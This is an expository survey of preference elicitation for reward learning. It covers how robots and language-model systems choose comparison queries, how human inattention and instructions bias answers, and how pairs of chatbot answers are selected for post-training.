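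Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slow vehicle. An impatient passenger would value overtaking at 10 points and slowing down at 6, while a cautious one would value them at 2 and 8. If both kinds of passenger are equally likely, slowing down is the better guess, with an average value of 7. If the car could tell which kind of passenger it had, it would choose the action that passenger prefers, worth 10 or 8 points, for an average of 9. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 2 points, and the car asks the passenger only if this exceeds a threshold set by its designers.

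Myers and colleagues tested this method by asking 22 people questions about a simulated car with five possible actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. These actions are easy to imagine. They also tested the method on a robot arm that pushed objects, but a program answered those questions, so the experiment didn't show whether people could answer them.

An action for a seven-jointed arm might be a list of seven small rotations. Few people could say whether it is better to turn the shoulder two degrees and the elbow one, or the shoulder one and the elbow two. The choice rule also assumes that people consider everything that follows, because it values each action by the total reward the robot would earn if it acted as well as possible afterwards. Myers and colleagues suggest showing both actions in a simulator and plan to filter out questions that remain hard to answer.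 But if the simulation runs long enough to show the consequences, people may judge the later movements more than the action itself.

Tian and colleagues point out that the same action can also lead to different outcomes, because the physical world is partly unpredictable. People need to see an outcome, and the researchers think there is still no universally good substitute for running the action on a real robot.

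### Options too dangerous to perform

Real demonstrations are slow even when they are harmless. To compare two control programs fairly, staff have to start both from nearly the same situation and reset the scene after each attempt. Dangerous movements are often ruled out altogether. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop and a person. They saw the movements only in simulation, because running arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe. Filtering out unsafe movements would have left only acceptable ones to compare, and reward models trained on such data tend to overrate bad behaviour.

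Filtering can limit simulated studies too. De Heuvel and colleagues removed every path with a collision before showing participants the rest, so their results can't show whether virtual reality changes how people compare a slow detour with a fast route that involves bumping into a box.

Simulation can include the collision, but people still have to judge how serious it is. A simulated care robot pressing too hard on a patient's arm could look much like one resting its hand there, and simulators also have trouble reproducing contact between objects. Tian and colleagues want video models to learn from a few real failures and then generate clips of others, but they expect these clips only to supplement real recordings.

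## Telling people what a comparison is about

Two ordinary, clearly displayed routes can still differ in several ways. An owner who picks one may have been thinking about the sofa, the speed or the coffee in the cup, but the system receives only her choice.

### When one feature decides the answer

Suppose the cup-carrying robot tracks three features: speed, distance from the sofa and how level it keeps the cup. The owner's true weights for these are 1, 2 and 4. Route A is one unit better than route B on both speed and distance, but one unit worse on keeping the cup level. The score difference is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so an owner who considered all three features would pick B 73% of the time.

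This owner has just had the sofa cleaned and considers only the distance from it. A scores 2 points higher on distance, so she picks A 88% of the time.

Suppose the robot already knows her first two weights and thinks the third is equally likely to be 4 or 2. If it were 2, A would be ahead by 1 point, and an attentive owner would pick A 73% of the time instead of 27%. When the real owner picks A, the robot becomes 73% sure that the weight is 2, which is wrong. After three such answers it is 95% sure, and it will carry her coffee less carefully than she wants. But she would have given the same answers whatever the third weight was, so they contained no information about how much she cares about the cup.

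Health researchers have estimated how often people ignore part of a question. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 1,432 Australians between pairs of health states, which varied in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. When the two states differed in all five, only 22% to 28% of people considered all five. When two of the five were the same in both states, the share rose to between 28% and 54%, depending on how the researchers constructed the questions. But in three of the four types of survey, the share who ignored all five also rose.

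Inattention also affected the estimated weights. Mobility, which came first in each description, mattered less among people who considered everything, and anxiety, which came last, mattered more. Jiang and colleagues caution that their statistical model may misclassify people who care little about an attribute as having overlooked it, so the true rate of inattention could be lower.

### Asking which feature mattered

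The most direct remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two simulated drives and then say which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their model makes the chance of naming feature f proportional to

exp(β · w_f · |ψ_f|)

where w_f is the feature's weight, ψ_f is the difference between the options on that feature, and β is how reliably people identify the biggest contribution. With β = 1, an attentive owner in the cup example would name the level cup 84% of the time.

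In a small pilot study, the extra question seemed to make people's comparisons more reliable. When two drives' scores differed by half a point, people picked the better drive an estimated 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their software chose pairs that differed in only a few features, to make the extra question more useful.

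Ten students then answered 20 queries of each kind. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. But the extra question meant that each query required two answers, so the result doesn't show which method learns more per minute.

Sometimes no single feature stands out. In one set of simulations, letting people skip the second question in such cases raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the software also accounted for likely skips in choosing queries, the probability fell to 0.23. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that volume removal, their measure for choosing queries, caused the drop.

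The extra question doesn't solve the problem of the distracted owner. The formula treats the feature she names as the most important one, but she would name the one she happened to be watching. If she says "distance from the sofa", the robot takes this as further evidence that she cares little about the cup. Her answer and her choice of A together make the robot 91% sure of the wrong weight, up from 73%. The software would also have to model what she looked at.

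People can only name features they understand, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a method that lets people explain their preferences in their own words and treats what they choose to mention as a sign of what matters to them. The software has to match their words to the right features, which is hard when a description is ambiguous.

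### Varying a few weights and fixing the rest

Another approach limits what the person has to judge. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the person to set one or a few weights while the software fixes the others at values that make the answer informative. They imagine her moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

In their example, Alice is setting up software to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She sets penalties for price and stopovers, and the software correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Later it books an overnight flight she doesn't want.

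A query can reveal the missing preference by removing the penalty for stopovers from both settings. One setting then books a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid travelling overnight. She can look at the flights each setting would book, so she doesn't have to work out her "true" weights.

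However, the other features can change even when their weights are held fixed. In the living room with four routes, raising the weight on speed can move the robot from route B to route A, which gains 0.1 in speed but loses 0.4 in clearance. An owner adjusting a slider marked "speed" could easily overlook that the robot now passes closer to the sofa.

In simulations with 20 features, adjusting one weight at a time worked well. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people, so they don't know how accurately real people would set the sliders.

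### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

A robot can also tell the person what to look at, but it first has to identify what it hasn't learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for evidence of this in demonstrations where a person guides the robot's arm through a task. If she keeps a mug upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances, she was probably concentrating on the mug. The software compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulated demonstrations by teachers who did or didn't attend to that feature. Wide variation can also mean that she doesn't care about a feature, so a language model first screens out those that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

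In that study, the robot asked for more demonstrations of the neglected feature. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, uses comparisons instead. People rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group had rated demonstrations at 31.7.

The new method uses the diagnosis twice. The first use is to set the informed prior, the probabilities that the system gives to possible weights before it asks any questions. If correlations between features are left out, the formula is

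P(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ λ_f (w_f − m_f)²)

Here m_f is the starting estimate for feature f, and λ_f is how firmly the system holds it:

| Feature | Starting estimate, m | Firmness, λ |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | The certainty of that estimate |
| Relevant but neglected | 0 | 0, so no value is favoured |
| Probably irrelevant | 0 | Higher when more of the language model's ten votes call it irrelevant |

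An ordinary system would start with whatever the demonstrations implied about the neglected features, and would use its first questions to correct that mistake. With the informed prior, most of the uncertainty is in the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain leads to pairs that differ in them.

The second use is to tell the person what to focus on. Before the comparisons, participants read "The robot is uncertain about how to handle" followed by a feature, such as distance to the laptop. The message then asked them to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories". The choice rule includes a matching attention term, β_f, for each feature:

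P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_f w_f ψ_f))

The software sets β_f to zero for every feature that the message doesn't name. In the cup example, if the message names distance from the sofa, the rule predicts that the owner will pick A 88% of the time whether her weight on a level cup is 4 or 2, so her choice of A correctly leaves the robot's estimate of that weight unchanged.

The explanation and the attention term are useful only together. When Merker and colleagues asked people for demonstrations focused on a named feature, the demonstrations improved the learned reward function only if the software modeled people as focusing on that feature. When it modeled them as paying equal attention to everything, the same demonstrations made the reward function worse.

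### Simulations and a study with twelve people

*Asking Smarter Questions* first tested its method in two simulated tasks: carrying a utensil past a stove and carrying coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of them. The test measured the true reward of the movements that the learned weights ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior alone beat the standard method by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

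The method did worse when it misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded a good estimate and needed several answers to recover.

The user study avoided this problem by giving the software the correct diagnosis. Twelve people each tried the standard and informed priors, both with and without an explanation. For safety, they compared simulated movements. Each of the four combinations involved two tasks of ten queries. In one task the robot needed to learn about distance to the laptop, and in the other about distance to a person.

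Both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward function. Each helped about equally alone, and using both helped most. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 25 without explanations to about 17 with them, whichever prior the robot used.

Participants knew the right answer in advance, though, because the researchers had told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore shows that a reminder helps people apply a goal they have been given, but not whether the method would reveal how much an owner cares about her own laptop, or what would happen if the robot named the wrong feature.

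### What focused answers leave out

In the simulations, the standard method leveled off lower with explanations than without them. With the informed prior, explanations made little difference when the teacher had neglected two features. When the teacher had neglected only one, the results peaked after a few queries and then declined.

Answers about one feature contain no information about how it trades off against the others. An owner who considers only distance picks the wider route whether her weight on distance is 1 or 4. The robot learns that she wants more room, but not how much speed she would give up for it.

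The robot still has to balance the features, and the method caps the overall size of the weights at 1. Suppose the demonstrations gave speed a weight of 0.6 and a level cup 0.8, which already reaches the cap because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If answers about the sofa then raise the weight on distance to 0.8, the other two have to shrink, to 0.36 and 0.48 if they keep their ratio. Distance now outweighs both, although nobody compared it with either.

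One likely reason explanations helped the standard method in the user study is that real people sometimes overlook features. Simulated people without an explanation always considered every feature, so they had no inattention to correct. The user study also stopped after ten queries per task, which may have been too early for the missing trade-offs to matter much.

Some participants disliked the restriction. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The two versions with explanations ranked slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

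Ignoring the instruction would cause a different error. If the owner in the cup example considers everything, she usually picks B because it keeps the cup level. But a robot that has asked about the sofa will take B as a sign that she doesn't mind passing close to it. If the robot initially considered weights of 2 and 0 on distance equally likely, it would now assign 81% probability to 0.

The researchers suggest widening the instruction to cover more features as the robot learns. They leave open when to do this and whether changing the instruction partway through would make the task harder.

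### Measuring a preference or shaping it

An instruction to focus on a feature may also change how much weight people give it. Suppose an owner's true weight on distance is 1, so 73% of the time she picks the route with one more unit of room. If the instruction makes her pick it 95% of the time, the software infers a weight of 3. It can't distinguish an owner who cares that much about distance from one who is just following the instruction carefully.

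In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, naming one feature made people less careful about others. When the robot asked about distance to a person, participants' distances from the laptop varied about three times as much as they did without the explanation. Participants also interpreted the explanations differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept as far away as they could.

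In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) steered people towards choosing in the way the software assumed they would. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of paths. Showing them each path's total score, or how far it fell short of the best possible play, moved their answers towards whichever measure they saw. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards total score, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the same game.

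Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this changes how people express their preferences without changing what they value. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring rules, but less certain for an owner who has never thought about how close a cup should pass to her laptop. Like some annotators of chatbot answers, she may form a preference only when asked.

Reminding people to consider everything can also change the results, although it is less selective than naming one feature. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022), in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, asked 960 Ethiopian farm households to choose between livestock markets with different facilities and fees. After six of the 12 choices, interviewers said that some earlier respondents had overlooked some of the services and that they expected people to consider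 them all. The estimated share who considered everything rose from about 6% to 18%.

The amount households would pay for a toilet without a cleaner fell from 3.53 to 1.97 birr, but the three most valued facilities stayed the same. Kassie and colleagues can't tell whether people tried harder or changed how much each facility mattered to them. Every household heard the reminder at the same point, so practice on the first six choices could also explain part of the change.

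A better test would randomly assign people to hear about the laptop, about the person or about neither, and later have everyone compare the same pairs without a prompt. If distance to the laptop still mattered more to those who had heard about it, the instruction would have had a lasting effect on their choices. A robot could also avoid presuming that a feature matters by first naming it and asking whether the person cares about it at all, as Merker and colleagues suggest.

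## Turning an abstract comparison into text

A simulator can turn a robot's control inputs into a motion, but no formula turns a list of topics into an article, so somebody has to write it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do the writing in OPEN, a system that learns which news stories a person would like to read.

### How OPEN writes a question

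1. **List the features.** GPT-4 names ten topics that might affect what people choose to read, starting with the most important. One list included politics, technology, food, travel and science.
2. **Set the starting probabilities.** Every weight starts centred on zero. The range of plausible weights is wider for topics near the top of the list, on the assumption that these affect people's choices more.
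3. **Calculate the query.** Each option has exactly two of the ten topics, which allows 45 options and 990 different pairs. The software picks the pair with the highest information gain.
4. **Put it into words.** GPT-4 turns the pair into a question and invents an article for each option, with a title and a one-sentence description.
5. **Update the weights** after the person picks an option.
6. **Predict.** GPT-4 rates real articles on the same ten topics, and the learned weights predict which ones the person would choose.

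Handa and colleagues chose ten topics, with two per option, because this best balanced mental effort and information in early tests. In 360 of the 990 pairs, the two options share a topic. For example, "food and science" against "travel and science" only tests food against travel, because science cancels out. But the language model still has to write two articles about science, and they won't be equally scientific.

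Step 6 uses a feature map, which takes a text and returns its ten numbers. Step 4 tries to run this map backwards, from numbers to text.

### Words against raw numbers

The experiment tested six combinations of question type and prediction method, with 39 to 48 people in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then saw 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles and chose one from each pair based on the headlines and opening lines. The main score measured how much the answers improved predictions of these choices, giving more weight to early improvements.

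In one condition, participants saw the calculated query as two lists of numbers, with a description of the topic each number stood for. The software chose queries and made predictions as usual, but it learned significantly less about people's preferences than when GPT-4 put the queries into words. One participant said they were "thoroughly confused" before working out what to click. Yet people reported similar mental effort in every condition, so a survey about effort would not have revealed the problem.

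This is direct evidence that putting a query into words makes it more useful. But the worded version added both a plain question and two invented articles, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the articles helped. Asking only "Would you rather read about food and science, or travel and science?" might have worked as well, and would have avoided most of the problems with generated articles.

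When OPEN made the predictions, its calculated questions also beat pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same list of topics. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of pairwise question. The complete OPEN system did better still, but it can't use free-text answers, so nobody could test open-ended questions with OPEN's predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which form of question gives a system more information. Some participants found the open-ended questions repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'".

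Another weakness of free text is that people may describe their own preferences badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI that saw only the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's later choices, against 71% for one that saw only the instructions. Seeing two choices was enough to match the accuracy of seeing the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, which suggests that the problem was people's writing, not language itself. However, people might mention things in answer to a chatbot's questions that they leave out of written instructions.

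### What the request leaves open

Some combinations of features make no sense. Almost any two news topics can appear in the same article, but if the list of features included "breaking news" and "looks back on a past decade", it would allow requests that no sensible article could meet. A request also rules out the topics it leaves out, so a request for food and science excludes health, business and politics, and few articles about food science avoid all three.

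Even a sensible request fits many texts. Articles about the chemistry of sourdough, a salmonella outbreak and the price of lab-grown meat all combine food with science, but a reader might love one and skip the others. The language model picks which article to write, and the calculation has no influence on that choice.

The text also has properties that nobody requested. OPEN's instructions limit the text about each article to one sentence, but they don't control how cheerful, alarming or technical it sounds. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), language models rewrote texts to change properties such as reading difficulty, formality and length. When asked to make a text harder to read, the models also tended to make it more formal. Requests that went against this tendency, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, produced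 larger errors than requests that followed it (medians of 0.535 and 0.404). The larger and newer models tested still had these side effects, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Such extras can change people's answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity. Length wasn't one of the seven, but it had the strongest association with the ratings of any feature measured. Among answers to the same prompt, being one standard deviation longer went with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. These are correlations, and invented headlines can't vary in length as much as chatbot answers can.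 Still, if one invented article sounds better informed because its description is longer, OPEN will attribute the reader's choice to the article's topics.

### A reader who dislikes politics

Suppose OPEN wants to compare food with travel, and requests one article on science and food and another on science and travel. The language model writes:

- **Option A:** "The Chemistry of Sourdough. A food scientist explains why wild yeast makes better bread."
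- **Option B:** "Crossing Greenland Before It Melts. Researchers ski across the ice sheet as governments break their climate promises."

Both fit the request at first glance, but rating them on all the topics might give these numbers:

| Topic | A, requested | A, measured | B, requested | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Food | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
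| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A reader might put a weight of 1 on science, food and travel, and −2 on politics. If the articles had matched the request, both would have scored 2, and she would have picked each half the time. The actual articles score 1.6 and 0.3, so she picks the sourdough article 79% of the time, mainly to avoid the politics.

OPEN updates its weights using the features it requested, not the features of the text. Suppose her other weights are already known, and OPEN assigns equal probability to her weight on food being 2 or 0. She actually likes food and travel equally, but when she picks the sourdough, OPEN raises the probability that the weight is 2, and that she prefers food to travel, to 73%.

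If the extra topics varied at random, such errors would partly cancel out over many questions. But if the language model repeatedly adds politics to articles about the climate, the errors will all be in the same direction, and asking more questions won't remove them.

### Running the text back through the feature map

A round-trip check would catch this problem before the reader sees the question:

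1. Write the two articles.
2. Have a separate model rate them on every feature, without seeing the request.
3. Subtract one set of ratings from the other and compare the result with the requested feature difference.
4. If they are too far apart, write new articles.

OPEN already has most of what this requires, since it rates real articles the same way when it makes predictions. However, it doesn't check the articles it generates.

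The measures that Chang and colleagues use for rewritten texts also work for the difference between two articles. They divide the error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes in other directions. A perfect pair of articles would score 0 on both. In the news example, the requested difference is +1 for food and −1 for travel. The measured difference is +1 for food, −0.5 for travel, −0.4 for science and −0.6 for politics. If we treat these differences as arrows, the measured arrow covers 75% of the requested distance in the right direction, so its miscalibration is 0.25. It also goes 0.80 units at right angles to that direction. Dividing this by the measured arrow's total length of 1.33 gives a side-effects score of 0.60.

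The software could keep the pair instead of rejecting it, and update the weights using the measured features. In the example, it would then assign a probability of only 61% to the reader's weight on food being 2, because someone who dislikes politics would probably have picked the sourdough anyway. This avoids rewriting, but the query differs from the one selected by the calculation and may be less informative.

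Rewriting until a text passes can take many attempts. Chang and colleagues found that telling a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem, but generating several versions and keeping the best one helped. With four attempts, a small model had a lower median error (0.404) than GPT-4.1 had with one (0.429). Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, the small model's average error was 0.210 with 128 attempts. Further training reduced its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, though side effects remained.

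The check can only detect what the feature map measures. If the ten features are all topics, the check will miss an alarming tone. Designers can easily add a word count and, with more difficulty, a rating for tone, but they can't list everything a reader might react to. If the same language model writes and rates the articles, it may make the same mistake in both steps, such as classifying broken climate promises as pure science.

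*RATE* (2024) describes another kind of round trip that doesn't need a complete list of features. A language model rewrites a text to change one property, such as whether it sounds positive, and then rewrites it again to change that property back. If nothing else had changed, a reward model should score the final texts the same as the originals, but the scores shifted, so the rewriting must have changed other things too, such as grammar or tone. This test can reveal changes nobody thought to measure, but only if they affect the reward model's scores.

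### Questions without a calculated target

Language models can also choose what to ask. A year before OPEN, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. The paper calls this generative active task elicitation (GATE). In different versions, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or generated examples for people to judge, including unusual ones they might not have thought of.

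The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes and then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments. Others wrote a short description of their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing news articles that the software picked either at random or for variety.

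GPT-4's questions led to better final predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions in every subject, although the study was too small to establish this for the stolen bread. In the article task, GATE methods, especially open-ended questions, did significantly better than labelling existing articles. But the software didn't choose those articles by information gain, so the result doesn't show that invented examples beat the best questions available from a pool.

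People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Concrete examples could also correct what people said they wanted. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

GATE doesn't have to turn numbers into text, so its questions can't fail to match a calculated request, but there is also no such request to check them against. One participant said no to an invented article about yoga and mental health. The participant may have disliked yoga, articles about mental health or the long analysis promised in the description. GATE keeps no explicit weights for these possibilities, so GPT-4 has to guess from the conversation.

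### Later systems

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reverses OPEN's order. A language model first writes a varied set of multiple-choice questions. The software then estimates how people with different preferences would answer each one, and asks the question with the highest information gain. Because the questions are already written when the software scores them, a question's lack of clarity can lower its score.

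In one example, the software tries to identify a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 because it splits the remaining candidates and has a clear answer for each. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores only 0.01 because the answer would be uncertain even if the software knew who the person was. A near tie between robot motions scores low for the same reason.

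Across several language models and types of target, this method won the game of 20 Questions 37.4 percentage points more often than simply telling the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations. But all the answers came from language models, and a question that a language model can answer may still confuse a person. The method also can't choose a question that the language model didn't generate.

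In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) keep OPEN's order but object that a language model invents its features, which may not predict real decisions. Their system recommends investment portfolios. It builds its questions from a catalogue of 75 portfolios with measured risks, returns and fees, and takes its starting probabilities from a survey of investors. It also rejects any proposed preference that combines conflicting features. Unlike OPEN, it can update the same set of weights from free-text answers as well as comparisons.

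After one question, GUIDE's recommendations fell short of the best portfolio by an average of 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five, the gaps were 0.038 and 0.560. A version of GUIDE that asked only pairwise questions did almost as well early on and better after 15 questions, when its gap was 0.027 and full GUIDE's was 0.081. Most of the advantage therefore came from the real data and from finding the right features, not from the variety of questions. However, a language model played all the investors, and their hidden preferences were weights on the same portfolio features that GUIDE uses, so the test favoured GUIDE over a system that had to invent its own features.

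Another way to deal with features that nobody requested is to check the system's interpretation with the person. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose between existing films or between actions in moral dilemmas. A language model had already named ten features for each topic, such as emotional depth and humour for films. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred about three of these features and could correct it. For example, someone who picked a sad film because it was also a comedy could tell the system so.

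When learning from choices alone, using the named features rather than ten random combinations of the underlying numbers raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people correct the inferences by accepting or removing each one added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. Letting them choose a level, from "prefer to skip" to "love", added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

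Participants who could accept or remove inferences about films preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though the predictions were no more accurate. People's approval is therefore not a reliable sign that the system has learned their tastes. Participants could also correct only the features on the list, so someone who chose a film for its length or lead actor would have had no way to say so.

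## Choosing which language model answers people compare

OPEN asks a language model to write a text with particular features. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually have it answer the same prompt (a user's request) several times, then use software to calculate each answer's features and ask people to compare two of the answers. Since the developers don't request particular features, they don't have to worry about whether the answers match them. They only have to decide which answers people compare.

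Eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts make 28,000 possible pairs, and generating answers costs far less than paying people to compare them. Developers often generate only a few answers per prompt and have annotators compare either one pair or every pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many more answers and spending the same labelling budget on the most useful pairs.

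### Optimal design with thousands of features

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that works out how to spend a limited number of measurements. For chatbot answers, it goes like this:

1. Turn each prompt and answer into a vector, φ, by reading off thousands of numbers inside a language model.
2. Subtract one answer's vector from another's to get the feature difference, ψ.
3. Calculate how much a label for each pair would reveal about the weights.
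4. Pick the set of pairs that would reveal the most together.
5. Collect the labels and estimate the weights again.

For the third step, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as

p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first answer. The term ψψᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries in ψ, so it is large when the answers differ a lot. The factor p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the choice is a toss-up, and falls to 0.0475 when one answer wins 95% of the time. The most informative pair therefore combines very different answers with an unpredictable choice. An annotator might have to weigh a warm, thorough answer with one doubtful claim against a curt answer that is entirely correct.

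Information from separate pairs adds up. A common method, D-optimal design, picks the batch whose combined table has the largest determinant, which is high only if the pairs cover every direction. Suppose there are two features and every choice is a toss-up. If one pair differs by one unit in the first feature and another by one unit in the second, the determinant is 0.0625. If the second pair instead differs by one unit in the first feature and only 0.1 in the second, the determinant is a hundred times smaller, because the two questions are almost the same.

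Some weights matter more than others to what the chatbot finally writes. Han and colleagues therefore choose pairs that minimise

tr(I Σ⁺) / n

Here n is the number of labels, Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each direction, and I measures how strongly each direction affects the chatbot's output. Σ⁺ is a form of inverse of Σ, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. They prove that, with enough labels, this expression determines, up to constant factors, how far the trained chatbot falls short of the best possible one.

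Suppose one direction affects the output four times as strongly as another. D-optimal design would divide the labels equally between them, giving a total error of 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10 units. Giving two-thirds of the labels to the first direction reduces the error to 9. The aim is similar to that of choosing a robot's queries based on what the robot would do. However, Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the criterion doesn't account for how close the two answers are.

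### Differences the model never produces

Sampling answers from a chatbot solves two problems of earlier methods, because every option is a real answer and nearly all are fluent, readable text. But annotators can compare only the differences that the chatbot happens to produce. If it always tells people who ask about mixing painkillers to check with a pharmacist, both answers in every pair contain that advice, so no comparison can show whether people value it.

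Han and colleagues point out that if all the answers to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions can't be learned however many comparisons people make. They have to rule out such cases to prove their result.

Generating more answers helps, but slowly. If the chatbot leaves out the pharmacist in 1% of its answers, the chance of getting both an answer that mentions the pharmacist and one that doesn't is about 2% with two answers, 8% with eight, 15% with 16, and 63% with 100.

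The answers a chatbot writes most often may not be the most useful ones to compare. In Han and colleagues' simulations, using a rule that favoured common answers led to poor learning, and adding more labels hardly helped.

Melikidze and colleagues get more variety by using 30 language models from 12 families. They also tell each model to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. But answers from a small model and a large one may differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout at once, so a single choice can't show which difference mattered.

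### Near ties, wide gaps or random pairs

Four studies from 2026 recommend different pairs. Besides the two already mentioned, they are *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* by Zhao and Jun, and a comparison with random selection by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They also got their labels from different places:

| Study | Pairs it favours | Source of the labels |
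|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Those that reveal most about the final chatbot's behaviour | A formula, a sentiment classifier and stored human choices |
| Zhao and Jun | Those whose winner is still in doubt | Stored human choices and a formula |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Those with a large gap in quality | A language model |
| Oh and colleagues | No clear advantage over random pairs | Reward models and language models |

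Zhao and Jun want the reward model to predict the winner of every pair. For that purpose, it is a waste of labels to refine a score difference that is already known to lie between 2 and 6. Their rule asks about the pair for which

margin of error − |estimated score difference|

is largest. That pair scores 2 − 4 = −2. Another pair, with an estimated difference of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, scores 0.2 and comes first, even though its difference is known much more precisely.

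In theory, this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true score difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard method that spreads its questions evenly needs about 10,000 labels, while Zhao and Jun's method needs about 200. But roughly half of those 200 labels must be independent answers to the one comparison with a difference of 0.1.

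They tested the rule on Anthropic HH, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices better than five rival methods. The resulting reward models were also better at picking the best of eight answers to a prompt, as scored by two other reward models. Some of the differences were within the margin of error. Each pair in the collection had one fixed label, so the test couldn't show what happens when people judge the same pair of nearly equal answers again.

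Han and colleagues first tested their method on simulated choices about 200 prompts with 16 answers each. It came 4% to 44% closer to the best possible chatbot than one rival and 58% to 61% closer than another. It also beat arbitrary selection in a test with film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. They then used it to select half of 160,800 labelled pairs from Anthropic HH. Chatbots trained on that half won comparisons more often than chatbots trained on an arbitrary half. People had labelled the training pairs, but GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons. Selecting half of a collection is also much easier than finding the few hundred pairs most worth a person's time.

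Melikidze and colleagues found the opposite of what Zhao and Jun's rule would suggest. They used the labels in two ways. One was to train a reward model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot itself to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The table shows the gain over the untrained model, on scales from 0 to 1:

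| How the software chose pairs | Chatbot trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Always a small and a large model from one family | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| One probably good answer and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

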